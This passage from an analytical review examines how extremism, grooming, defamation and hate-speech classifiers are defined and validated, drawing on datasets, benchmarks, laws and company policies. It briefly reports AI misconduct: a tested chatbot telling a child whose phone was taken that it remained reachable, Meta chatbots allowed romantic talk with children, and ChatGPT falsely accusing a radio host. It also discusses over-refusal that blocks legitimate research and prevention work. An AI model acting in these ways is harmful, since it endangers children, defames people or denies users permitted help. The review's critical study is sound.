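Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, tried to cover more than one ideology and more than a yes-or-no label. Their dataset, COUNTER, contains about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic, from sources including Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan. A contractor found them using keywords linked to geopolitical events. Most of the English and French posts are far-right, and most of the Arabic ones are jihadist. Each post has one of six labels for its level of radicalization:

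1. neutral or negative, meaning no sign of radicalization
2. expressing radical views
3. using radical propaganda
4. association with a radical group
5. dehumanizing outsiders
6. calling for violent action against others

A separate five-point scale rates how strongly the post calls for action.

The six levels describe different kinds of speech, although they look like stages that a person might pass through. Someone who dehumanizes immigrants without knowing any group would get level 5, while a group's treasurer who posts politely about membership fees would get level 4, even though an assessor might worry more about the treasurer. A post can also fit several levels at once.

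The contractor, whom Riabi and colleagues describe as an expert, labeled all the posts first. The researchers didn't know in detail how the contractor had worked, so they hired two trained linguists to relabel the French posts and some of the English ones. Both linguists were native French speakers and fluent in English. One was a practicing Muslim of North African background in her late twenties, and the other was a European Catholic in her early forties with left-wing views. The researchers gave them the contractor's task description and left room for personal interpretation, because they wanted to study how people's judgments vary.

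The table shows agreement among all three labelers, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

| | French (2,624 posts) | English (921 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of radicalization | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Call for action | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Agreement in English was low enough to make any single label doubtful, and it also limits what an accuracy score can mean. Even in French, where agreement was better, a model trained on the contractor's labels for calls for action scored 66 out of 100 against those labels but 53 against the majority view of the three labelers. The score is an average across the categories of F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. A company would have to decide whose view of a call for action to use before it could say how accurate its classifier was.

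Low agreement doesn't show that radicalization is meaningless or that nobody can recognize it. The instructions invited subjective answers, so some disagreement was intended. This form of kappa also counts a disagreement between neighboring levels as heavily as one between the lowest and the highest. And the labelers saw only posts, so we can't infer from their disagreement how well people would agree after an interview.

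The linguists' English was probably not the main problem, because they agreed with each other more on English posts that a language model had written for the project (0.51 on the level and 0.40 on calls for action) than on real English posts (0.33 and 0.17). The artificial posts may have been easier to label because they sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords. The linguists also found the real English posts much cruder and more violent in tone than the French ones, and calls for action are harder to pick out if nearly every post is abusive.

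Riabi and colleagues used the artificial posts to test for bias. They invented user profiles with different religions, jobs, nationalities and political views, then had the language model write posts for each profile. In English, their classifier put a larger share of posts in the lowest category for calls for action for some ethnic groups than for others, with a gap of 46 percentage points between the highest and lowest shares. That gap could partly reflect what the language model wrote for each group. On a second measure, which compares posts that humans gave the same label, the gap between ethnic groups was 68 points. The gaps for gender were only 6 and 5 points on the two measures. In French, the largest gaps were between jobs and between places of residence.

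This is a reason to test a classifier on real users from different groups, but the size of the gaps means little. Both measures compare the two most extreme groups, and some groups made up only 1% or 2% of the English set, so a few posts could produce a large difference.

Riabi and colleagues warn that using such models to profile people or prosecute them in advance would be a gross misuse. They see the models as a source of context for human analysts, and they share the full dataset only with researchers who ask for it.

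### Coded words and competing definitions

Extremist groups also invent words that outsiders don't understand. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and from Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships. In one Incels post, "roping" meant suicide and "going ER" meant committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, interpreted "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as extreme distress or rage. A classifier that made the same mistakes could miss a threat.

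The best model reached an F1 of 80% at identifying in-group words from Incels and 64% for Stormfront. The difference may be partly because in-group words were more common among the Incels candidates (1,401 of 3,050) than the Stormfront candidates (399 of 3,050). Llama 3.3 correctly defined 45% of the Incels words when given only the word, and 90% when also given full instructions and ten posts that used it. Newer models presumably know more of these words, but the groups keep inventing new ones.

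Recognizing incel vocabulary doesn't identify dangerous users. The experts who labeled the words judged whether seeing one in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. That is a sensible test of in-group language, but members also use this language to talk about exercise and skin care, and outsiders pick it up. "Looksmaxxing", which means trying to improve one's appearance, has spread far beyond incel forums, so a teenager's question to a chatbot about it is weak evidence that the teenager belongs to the group or is dangerous.

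The choice of definition matters even when the language is plain. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) tested three definitions of extremism on 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. The definitions came from the British government and the extremism researchers Alex Schmid and J. M. Berger. The language model Gemma 4 applied each definition, and GPT-4o mini rechecked the documents it flagged. Mattheis, an expert in extremist speech, then read ten documents for each definition.

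| Definition | What it centers on | Flagged by Gemma 4 | Judged extremist, out of ten read |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | An ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that attacks rights or democracy | 195 | 5 |
| Schmid | Antidemocratic and intolerant politics, usually at the far left or right | 205 | 3 |
| Berger | The belief that one's own group needs hostile action against another | 301 | 2 |

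With ten documents per definition, the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The errors are more informative. Six of the 30 documents were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles about extremism or terrorism. Another four were political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, which Mattheis couldn't judge without local context. None of the 30 was jihadist propaganda, perhaps because platforms remove it more thoroughly. A detector trained mainly on Islamic State material would have had little to detect here.

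### Four people who send the same text

Nikolaev and Mattheis prompted the models to use only a document's content and to ignore its source and author. This is reasonable for filtering training data, but in a chatbot it would remove most of the information that distinguishes one user from another.

Suppose four people paste the same leaflet into a chatbot and ask for an English translation. The leaflet says, "They will never leave us in peace. Whoever waits is helping them. Join us now."

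| Sender | Reason for asking | What an assessor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | A contact sent it, and he wants to reply | How close he is to the group and whether he would act |
| Researcher | She is comparing recruitment leaflets | Whether the project is real |
| Journalist | He is checking a quotation for an article | Whether he really works for a news outlet |
| Former member | She wants to show a counselor what once persuaded her | When she left and whether the group still contacts her |

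The label "recruitment propaganda" fits the text in all four cases, but "this user is becoming radicalized" fits the recruit at most. If the former member then describes her years in the group, her own words could get level 4 in COUNTER, because that level includes references to taking part in a group's activities.

More of the conversation would help distinguish the journalist from the recruit. The journalist may ask who printed the leaflet, and the recruit may ask how to respond to it. But a recruit can claim to be a journalist, and a real journalist may not say why they are asking. Months of chats could show a user's growing attachment to a group, which is closer to the process scholars call radicalization. To validate a classifier that detects this process, researchers would need assessments of the users over the same months, and none of the datasets described here includes them.

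A translation with some background about the group would probably suit all four senders, so the chatbot doesn't have to work out which one it is talking to. But an operator that wants to ban or report someone has to work out which of the four that person is.

### Limiting what the model writes

A classifier of extremist content can be valid for limiting what a model produces even if its scores can't be used to assess the user. A new recruitment leaflet aimed at lonely teenagers, for example, can do harm no matter who requested it, because anyone can copy and post it. For this use, the operator needs evidence that the classifier detects usable propaganda, which experts can provide by reading the model's outputs.

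A classifier can have very different error rates when it is used to detect extremist propaganda and when it is used to identify people being recruited. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 1,000 conversations, and expert readers confirm that 900 contain extremist propaganda. If the user is being recruited in 30 of the 1,000, the positive predictive value is 90% for propaganda and 3% for recruits. Even if the classifier recognized propaganda perfectly, the second figure would barely change.

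The category still has to be defined correctly when a classifier labels model outputs. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark for extremist content that models generate, uses a severity scale from 0 to 4. In its instructions to the grading model, a sentence calling the government's handling of a situation suspicious scores 1. An appeal to join "the resistance" and bring down "the regime" scores 4, though it could be dialogue from a novel about occupied France. Blocking everything that scores above 0 would block a lot of ordinary political writing.

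Blocking outputs also hinders legitimate work. Riabi and colleagues needed extremist posts for their bias test, and they got them from a model whose developers had intentionally left out the usual safety training. A commercial chatbot with an output filter that worked as intended would presumably have refused to provide them.

AI companies' rules cover both content and users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, prohibits using its products to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism" or to provide "material support" for organizations or individuals associated with it. An earlier version instead prohibited depicting support for them, which could cover a novelist who writes a sympathetic terrorist. "Material support" comes from criminal law and suggests practical help. But the policy doesn't define the phrase and applies it to individuals and "hateful behavior"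 as well as terrorist groups, so it is broader than the American offense.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", and also do not define terrorism. They separately bar customers from predicting, solely from personal traits or profiling, whether someone will commit a crime. A customer who used ChatGPT to score employees as likely terrorists from their religion and reading habits would break that rule.

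Anthropic says in its policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This fits the evidence, because a block is mainly a judgment about the text. But the company may suspend or ban users it suspects of violations, and a reviewer who counted five blocked requests as five signs of extremism would be mistaking judgments about text for judgments about a person. The researcher with her leaflets could easily trigger five blocks in an afternoon. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may not fully capture a user's intent, which is one reason it has people review flags.

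## Grooming: from a criminal offense to labeled chat logs

Grooming is the process by which someone, usually an adult, prepares a child for sexual abuse, often by gaining the child's trust and persuading them to keep secrets. Many countries punish parts of this process even if no abuse follows. Researchers who build grooming detectors have mostly used chat logs in which adult volunteers posed as children. AI companies now apply the word to conversations with chatbots.

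### The elements of the offense

England and Wales have two relevant offenses under the Sexual Offences Act 2003. American federal law punishes enticement. The Lanzarote Convention, a 2007 Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to criminalize the online solicitation of children.

| Law | Age | Knowledge | Purpose | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual Offences Act, section 15A | Adult of 18 or over; child under 16 | No reasonable belief that the child is 16 or over | Sexual gratification | A message that is sexual or invites a sexual reply |
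| Sexual Offences Act, section 15 | The same | The same | A sexual offense against the child during or after a meeting | After at least one contact, meeting the child, arranging to, or traveling to do so |
| US federal enticement law | Child under 18; no minimum age for the accused | Acts knowingly; with a decoy, believes the person is a minor | Illegal sexual activity | Persuading, inducing, enticing or coercing, or trying to |
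| Lanzarote Convention, article 23 | Adult; child below the national age of consent | Acts intentionally | Sexual abuse or the production of abuse images | An online proposal to meet, followed by concrete steps toward a meeting |

A chat log mainly shows conduct. A 17-year-old and a 40-year-old could send the same sexual message to a 15-year-old, but only the 40-year-old could commit the offense in section 15A. The log may not show either person's age or how old the sender believed the recipient was. Courts establish these facts from identity documents, seized devices and testimony.

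An adult who sends sexual messages to another adult posing as a child can still be convicted. In England the charge is an attempt, because the full offense requires a real child, and the American statute covers attempts explicitly. This makes sense because criminal law judges what the accused believed and intended. A conviction is therefore good evidence about the offender, but little evidence of how a conversation with a real child would have gone.

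### Grooming as a process

Psychologists define grooming more broadly. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (Lykousas and Patsakis, 2020) quotes a definition by Craven and colleagues in which a person "prepares a child, significant others, and the environment" for abuse. Some of this preparation targets parents or other adults and would never appear in a chat with the child.

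In a 2020 study, the psychologists Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic and a colleague tested their own model of grooming by asking experts to rate whether its proposed stages and behaviors belonged to grooming. The resulting model has 42 behaviors in five stages: choosing a victim, gaining access, building trust, desensitizing the child to sexual content and contact, and maintaining the situation after abuse. The ratings are evidence of content validity, but they don't show which behaviors distinguish grooming from ordinary care, since good teachers and coaches also build trust. Jeglic and Winters later compared reports from adults who had been abused as children with reports from adults who hadn't. The behaviors in the desensitization stage separated the groups best, which suggests that the earlier stages are harder to tell from ordinary kindness. The model describes in-person grooming,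 so a developer who applies it to chat has to decide which behaviors have an equivalent in text.

The legal and psychological definitions can lead to different labels for the same conversation. One sexual message to a 13-year-old can be a crime under section 15A, but it hardly amounts to the process psychologists call grooming. Weeks of friendly messages from an adult who plans abuse would be grooming to a psychologist, but they wouldn't meet section 15A until the adult wrote something sexual or encouraged the child to. A codebook that uses "grooming" without defining it leaves labelers to choose between these definitions.

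### Perverted Justice and PAN 2012

Researchers rarely see real grooming conversations, partly because the legal proceedings are confidential (*Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs*, 2023). Most have used logs from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms. The group published the chats and helped the authorities convict the people who approached its decoys. Lykousas and Patsakis credit it with more than 620 convictions. Vogt, Leser and Akbik's *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (2021) reports that the group ended its decoy operations in 2019.

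In 2012, PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, mixed these logs with conversations from other sites and asked teams to find the offenders. The other conversations came from IRC, an old chat-room system, and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. These conversations included sexual chats between consenting adults. The figures below come from *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (Liu, Suen and Ormandjieva, 2017), and other papers' counts differ slightly.

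| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 66,927 | 155,128 |
| Users | More than 97,000 | More than 218,000 |
| Users labeled as predators | 142 | 254 |
| Conversations labeled as predatory | 2,016 | 3,684 |

The organizers split a chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, so one "conversation" may be a small piece of a long exchange. Vogt and colleagues report that complete chats with offenders averaged about 2,000 messages.

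PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) instructed competing teams to find whoever was "trying to convince the other(s) to provide some sexual favour". This wording mentions neither age nor belief, so it would also cover an adult who pesters another adult. The labels were narrower than the instructions because all the offenders in the data came from decoy operations.

Teams did well at identifying offenders. The winning team named 204 users, 200 of them correctly, and missed 54 of the 254 offenders. In 2017, Liu and colleagues identified 206 of the 254 (a sensitivity of 81%) with no false accusations (a precision of 100%).

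The teams did much worse on a second task, picking out the lines most distinctive of an offender's behavior. The best score was 0.48 out of 1, on a measure that favors sensitivity over precision. The team that won the first task scored 0.0002 on the second, possibly because of a problem with its submission. The task was also poorly defined. Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* that teams had no guidelines on which posts counted as grooming.

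Peersman and colleagues wrote their own rules for the second task, based partly on stages of grooming described by other researchers. They left out building a friendly relationship because they didn't find it distinctive of offenders. Yet *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) applied a six-stage psychological model to chat logs and found that forming a relationship was the most prominent stage. Leaving out relationship-building probably reduced false alarms, but the filter then measured only the more openly sexual or suspicious parts of grooming.

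### Decoys and convicted offenders

A decoy wants to keep the conversation going until there is enough evidence, while a child may be frightened, change the subject, tell a parent or stop replying. Lykousas and Patsakis argue that children would probably have responded differently from the volunteer decoys, and that this could have changed how the offenders wrote. The volunteers also couldn't send pictures or video when asked. Offenders who wanted those quickly would have moved on, so the logs contain few such offenders.

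The linguists Emily Chiang and Tim Grant studied one offender's conversations with 20 real victims and found overt pressure and extortion. In 2018 they and another linguist searched Perverted Justice's logs for the same behavior and found hardly any. The comparison relies on a single offender, but the result is plausible because an offender has little reason to threaten a decoy who is already cooperating. A classifier trained on these logs would have few examples of coercion to learn from, although coerced children may need help most urgently.

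*Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a wider review, cites computational work showing that groomers assess risk, control the conversation and arrange meetings differently with real adolescents than with adults posing as them. The review doesn't report how large these differences are. Few researchers have been able to measure them, and Vogt and colleagues knew of only one detection study that used real grooming chats. Those chats came from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children, and are not publicly available.

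The logs also over-represent people who were caught. To appear in them, an offender had to approach strangers in a public chat room, fail to recognize a decoy and write enough to be convicted. Someone who grooms a niece or a pupil by text message would not appear. In a 2022 survey of 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28, David Finkelhor and colleagues found that the perpetrators of most types of online sexual abuse were mainly partners, friends and acquaintances rather than strangers from the internet. The survey covered more than grooming, but it gives reason to doubt that a classifier trained on strangers' chat logs would recognize grooming by someone the victim already knows.

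### Learning the source instead of the offense

In the PAN data, every predatory conversation came from one source, and the rest came from elsewhere. A model could therefore score well by recognizing the source's style, as it could with labels taken from a support forum. Lykousas and Patsakis warn that the reported scores may be too high because nobody removed platform-specific cues.

| Type of conversation | In the PAN 2012 data? |
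|---|---|
| Adult grooms a decoy | Yes, all of the positives |
| Adult grooms a real child | Not among the positives |
| Decoy has an innocent conversation | No |
| Two teenagers flirt | Unknown, because the data give no ages |
| Consenting adults talk about sex | Yes, as negatives |
| Users discuss games or programming | Yes, as negatives |

The data contains no innocent chats between decoys and other users (third row). With such chats, researchers could detect a model that had learned to recognize decoys, because it would wrongly flag them. The negative examples could also contain a few undetected offenders, since Omegle paired strangers anonymously and some of its users were children.

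Some results look as though models were relying on where the chat logs came from. Peersman and colleagues found that their system sometimes labeled both people in a conversation as predators. They suspected that the decoys had echoed the offenders' vocabulary. They may be right, but a model that had learned the style of the logs would make the same error. When they made the system choose one person in each such conversation, false positives in their validation data fell from ten to three.

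An earlier experiment by Bogdanova and colleagues, described in the same paper, separated offenders' chats from general chat with 92% accuracy and from adults' sexual chats with 94% accuracy. The sexual chats would presumably be harder to separate. The difference is small and may be chance, but it could also mean that the model had partly learned to tell websites apart.

A classifier can perform worse even on new data from the same sources. Peersman and colleagues' system found 85% of offenders in its validation data but 60% in the competition's test set, and its precision fell from 94% to 89%. Children's messages on a current platform would differ much more from the competition data, and a company can't use the PAN scores to estimate how much accuracy it would lose.

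Vogt and colleagues built a newer dataset, PANC, that keeps 497 chats with offenders at full length, so researchers can measure how early a system flags a chat. It still combines Perverted Justice's chats with PAN's negatives. The pieces of predatory chat average 64 messages and the other pieces average 36, so length is also a clue to the label. Vogt and colleagues discuss many of the dataset's limits and say their models aren't ready for real use.

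### How social science and computing define the problem

An and colleagues reviewed research on online grooming up to December 2025. They conclude that social scientists treat it as a process involving the victim's circumstances, gradual manipulation and prevention, while computer scientists have mostly reduced it to classifying people or conversations as predatory. Of the computing papers they sorted by aim, 32 (73%) were about detection, only four (9%) tried to identify stages of grooming, and one examined victims' traits.

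Although the two fields differ, social scientists don't often study the grooming process itself either. In the same review, only five social science papers (9%) focused on the stages of grooming, while 25 focused on what puts children at risk. The review also lists 16 computing papers and six social science papers that used Perverted Justice's logs, so agreement between a psychological model and a classifier may reflect only the data they share.

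Researchers can base the labels on the psychological definition. For *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2022), an expert with a background in forensic psychology labeled 6,772 of offenders' messages for 11 behaviors drawn from a theory of grooming. The messages came from 24 chats, and labeling them took more than 600 hours. At that rate, labeling the roughly 850 chats in the full collection would take over 21,000 hours.

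The team then had a rater score a model's predictions for 645 of the messages. The two sets of human labels had a kappa of 0.80, and the model's average kappa with the humans was 0.62. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the later rater saw the model's answers. The model recognized compliments as building rapport but missed everyday questions, such as one about a school vacation. Giving it five messages at a time instead of one raised its F1 for rapport from 61% to 81%, though the results varied a lot between runs. This supports treating grooming as a process, since interpreting a question about a vacation requires the surrounding messages.

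These labels have a much clearer meaning than PAN's, but they describe conversations with decoys, and a real 12-year-old might not have received the same messages.

### When one party is a chatbot

All of this research concerns conversations between two people. A conversation with a chatbot can involve grooming in at least three ways, and the person with the criminal purpose, if there is one, has a different role in each.

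| Situation | Who may have the purpose | What the conversation can show |
|---|---|---|
| An adult asks for help with grooming a child | The user | The request and sometimes the reason for it |
| A child describes being groomed | Someone outside the conversation | The child's account, perhaps with copied messages |
| The chatbot sexualizes a conversation with a minor | Nobody in the conversation | What the chatbot wrote, and the user's age if stated or estimated |

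In the first situation, the adult is talking to software and may not have contacted a child yet. Section 15A would not apply, although other offenses might. The useful category is requests for help with grooming, which a classifier can look for without establishing that an offense has occurred.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts imitate people who want to harm a child, and others imitate children who may be harmed by their own use of AI. Child-protection and clinical specialists reviewed prompts in the relevant categories. A response fails if it makes it easier to harm a child or, when the user is a child, reinforces a harmful pattern. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 failed less often than GPT-5.4 overall, but it failed on 47% of the prompts about online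 grooming and exploitation.

The standard behind these rates is moderately reliable. When a second parent rated responses to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. Three language models graded the full test, with Claude Opus 4.6's grades given 70% of the weight. This weighting could favor Anthropic's models, but the graders agreed with parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55.

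The benchmark measures only failures to refuse or redirect, so a model that refused every prompt would pass 99.9% of the test. Graders were also told to disregard any fictional, professional or protective reason for a request. Ignoring such reasons is reasonable for limiting what a model writes but works less well for identifying offenders, as with extremist propaganda. Every model failed one grooming prompt framed as a request to translate teenage slang, and a worried parent who had found messages on a child's phone might make a similar request.

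Refusals can also block prevention work such as SERI, a chatbot that simulates grooming conversations to teach young people to recognize them (An et al.).

In the second situation, the child's message may contain the same words as a groomer's, especially if the child pastes in the conversation. A classifier that labels text as grooming would be right to flag the message, but an operator that then blocked it or banned the account would be punishing a possible victim. None of CAREBench's 12 categories specifically covers a child who reports being groomed by someone else, so a model's score doesn't show how well it handles such reports.

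The pasted conversation most closely matches the data researchers have used because it contains messages from two people. Unlike a researcher reading an old log, the chatbot can also ask the child how old the other person is and whether the child feels safe. The child may not know the other person's real age, and an operator can't check it. But the chatbot doesn't need proof of an offense to take the child seriously and suggest contacting a trusted adult or a helpline.

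The third situation doesn't fit the legal definition, because a chatbot is not a person of 18 or over and does not seek sexual gratification, and the child may have started the roleplay. None of this changes the harm to the child, but it shifts the legal questions to the company, including what it knew and what it allowed. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that had permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

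A workable category would drop the purpose and keep the other elements, for example "sexual or romantic output to a user who is probably a minor". Similarly, California's SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This is easier to check than a purpose, but it is narrow, because a chatbot could spend weeks in a romantic roleplay with a 13-year-old without giving that direct instruction.

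CAREBench excludes sexualized content, so it can't measure this situation either, but it does include a related failure. After a simulated child's parents took away the child's phone, one model told the child that it would still be available on other devices. If an adult stranger had written this, a psychologist would probably see an attempt to separate the child from the parents, but when a chatbot writes it, it is better described as output that encourages dependence.

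### How companies define and act on these categories

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits "grooming of minors" without defining it. The same list has separate bans on sexual roleplay involving minors and on exposing minors to sexual content, so the company can act on a sexual roleplay without deciding whether anyone is grooming a child. The post applies these rules to users and developers. It doesn't explain how the company distinguishes a user who seeks to harm a child from a child who describes abuse.

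Trained staff review what OpenAI's classifiers flag, as in other categories. The company bans people who try to create or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that the company's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time.

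OpenAI can compare an upload with digital fingerprints of abuse images that experts have already identified, and a match shows that the file is one of those images. Grooming has no such fingerprint, so flagging it depends on a judgment about age, context and purpose.

OpenAI's report on the first half of 2025 says that the company also notifies NCMEC when it identifies "child endangerment", a broader term than grooming (OpenAI, 2025). Several reports to NCMEC may concern the same user or the same content, so the number of reports is not a count of offenders or children. Since 2024, American law has required online providers to report apparent enticement once they know of it, so the legal definition matters even to a company whose own policy is broader.

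Grooming classifiers are unusually hard to test, mainly because conversations with real children are difficult to get, and the children's privacy is a good reason to keep access limited. OpenAI points out that American law also prohibits testing models with abuse material, even simulated material. This rule is a bigger obstacle for image classifiers, because a text conversation about grooming isn't necessarily illegal to possess.

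In April 2026 OpenAI published its *Child Protection Blueprint*, a set of policy proposals. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026), the proposals aim to update laws on AI-generated abuse material, improve companies' reports and build protections into AI systems. One goal of the blueprint is to identify risks earlier, which for grooming means flagging conversations when they look most like ordinary friendship.

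The best system that Vogt and colleagues tested for early detection caught 96% of predatory chat segments with a precision of 82%, but about 11% of the segments in its test set were predatory. If only one in 1,000 segments were predatory, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%. That might be enough to justify showing a child safety advice, but not reporting anyone to the police.

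## Legal offenses as categories in general-purpose safety classifiers

General-purpose safety classifiers check a chatbot's input and output for many kinds of harm, and several of their categories are named after crimes or other legal wrongs. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers, for example, have categories called "Defamation", "Sex Crimes" and "Non-Violent Crimes". As with grooming and terrorism, a court applying the legal definitions would consider facts that a chat often doesn't contain.

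### From Meta's six categories to the MLCommons list

The first Llama Guard had six categories, none of them for defamation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the list as covering "legal and policy risks". Hate shared a category with violence, so a slur and a plan for an attack could get the same label. Meta's in-house red team, which usually tries to provoke harmful output, labeled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses.

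Later versions of Llama Guard use a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. Microsoft's model description, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists the 13 MLCommons hazards plus one for abuse of code-running tools, and NVIDIA describes Llama Guard 4 the same way. MLCommons wrote its list for a benchmark that grades chatbots' answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions used in that benchmark, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the wording used for Llama Guard.

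| Category | MLCommons | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | "verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person" | "verifiably false and likely to injure the person's reputation" |
| Hate | "demean or dehumanize people" because of sensitive personal characteristics | "hateful toward people" because of protected characteristics; also "negative stereotypes" |

Meta and MLCommons define defamation in nearly the same way, but Meta's hate category is wider. A mild joke about humorless Germans would probably break Meta's rule on stereotypes, although few people would say the joke dehumanizes anyone. MLCommons also makes exceptions for stories and educational material.

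Developers can give Llama Guard only the category names, without Meta's descriptions. The model then interprets "defamation" using whatever it learned to associate with the word in training.

The MLCommons labels are weak evidence about any single category. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to decide whether a response was unacceptable under any of the definitions, but annotators didn't have to decide which one, so high agreement among them wouldn't show that people can recognize defamation.

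### The elements of defamation

In the United States and England, defamation is mainly a civil wrong, for which the injured person sues. Germany also treats it as a crime. American courts generally look for five elements.

| Element | What a court considers | What a chat can show |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Whether the words state a fact, and whether it is true | The words, but often not whether they are true |
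| Publication | Whether anyone besides the person concerned received the statement | That the chatbot told the user, but not what the user did next |
| Identifiable person | Whether readers would know who is meant | Often, if the chat includes a full name |
| Harm | Damage to reputation, which courts presume for some accusations | How damaging the claim sounds |
| Fault | At least carelessness about the truth; for public figures, a knowing or reckless falsehood | Occasionally, if the user admits inventing the claim |

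Llama Guard's defamation category covers false statements likely to harm a person, but omits the legal requirements of publication and fault. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The answer fits Llama Guard's category, and blocking it would have been right, but Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI in a Georgia court in 2025. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer, and the court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had shown neither fault nor recoverable damages.

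The hardest part is detecting whether an accusation is false. A classifier may recognize an invented crime by a famous politician, but it can't determine whether a user's landlord was convicted of theft. If it flags serious accusations in general, it will also flag a tenant's request for help writing a truthful complaint.

### Incitement to hatred in EU law

The EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to punish people for intentionally "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against certain groups or their members. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) used German court decisions to work out what these terms mean.

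| Element | Meaning | What a chat can show |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | Defined by race, color, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin | Usually, unless the reference is coded |
| Inciting | Trying to influence other people's feelings or thinking, beyond expressing contempt | The wording, but not whether it is meant for anyone else |
| Hatred or violence | Creating or strengthening hostility, or making others determined to attack | Calls for violence more easily than hatred |
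| In public | Reaching the public | Rarely, since a chat is normally private |
| Intent | Acting intentionally | Sometimes, if the user explains the purpose |

Zufall and colleagues studied social media posts, so they could assume the public element of incitement. That element is usually missing in a private chat. Someone who rants about Muslims to a chatbot isn't inciting anybody, but someone who asks it for a leaflet with the same content may be about to incite others.

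Llama Guard's list of protected characteristics also differs from the EU's minimum standard by including disability, sex, sexual orientation and serious disease. Member states can protect more groups than the minimum requires, and Germany also protects "sections of the population", such as refugees.

The United States has no general offense of hate speech, because the First Amendment protects most hateful expression. Prosecutors can still charge people for true threats, or for speech that is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. An American company that blocks "hate" for American users is therefore mostly enforcing its own policy rather than a law.

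### Splitting the offense into smaller decisions

Zufall and colleagues turned the EU offense into yes-or-no questions about whether a post refers to a group or to a person as a member of one, whether the group is defined by a protected characteristic, and whether the post incites hatred or violence. A post counts as punishable if every answer is yes.

They first tried this on 156 invented German posts. Prosecutors who relied on their training agreed well with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed poorly. Laypeople who answered the separate questions agreed more, both with one another and with the prosecutors.

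Two laypeople labeled all of the roughly 1,000 posts in the main dataset, and a lawyer labeled 101 of them. The table gives the range of kappas across the three pairs of annotators.

| Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Post has a target group | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Post incites violence | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Post incites hatred | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| Post is punishable | 0.33 to 0.43 |

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. The figures suggest that the disagreement is more specifically about "inciting hatred", the part of the test that depends most on case law. Agreement may be low partly because positive cases were rare, since only 14 posts in the final data incited hatred and only 40 were punishable.

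A language model trained to predict punishability directly had a precision of 69% and a sensitivity of 28%. Combining separate models for the smaller questions gave a precision of 41% and a sensitivity of 43%. F1 rose only from 0.39 to 0.42, but a developer could see where the system failed, because the model for violence had an F1 of 0.72 and the one for hatred had 0.11. Splitting the test also lets a developer change the list of groups for another country without relabeling the conduct. Zufall and others had already divided German defamation offenses into yes-or-no decisions in 2019.

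The data included 425 tweets that earlier researchers had labeled as abusive or insulting. Fewer than 1% of them were punishable, so if a perfect abuse detector were used to identify punishable tweets, more than 99% of the tweets it flagged in this group would be false positives.

### Asking language models to apply legal definitions

Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) used the legal definitions in full in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*. They collected eleven definitions: two from Canada's Criminal Code, four from Canadian human rights codes and five from social media platforms' rules. Law students then judged 488 posts from existing datasets of toxic or hateful speech. The students agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.62) and found that only 22 posts met any of the definitions. Two of the existing datasets had labeled 16 of 30 sampled posts as hate,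 but the students found no violation in any of the 30. In one of those posts, the writer asked why anyone would lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". The students considered this discriminatory, but not hate speech in the legal sense.

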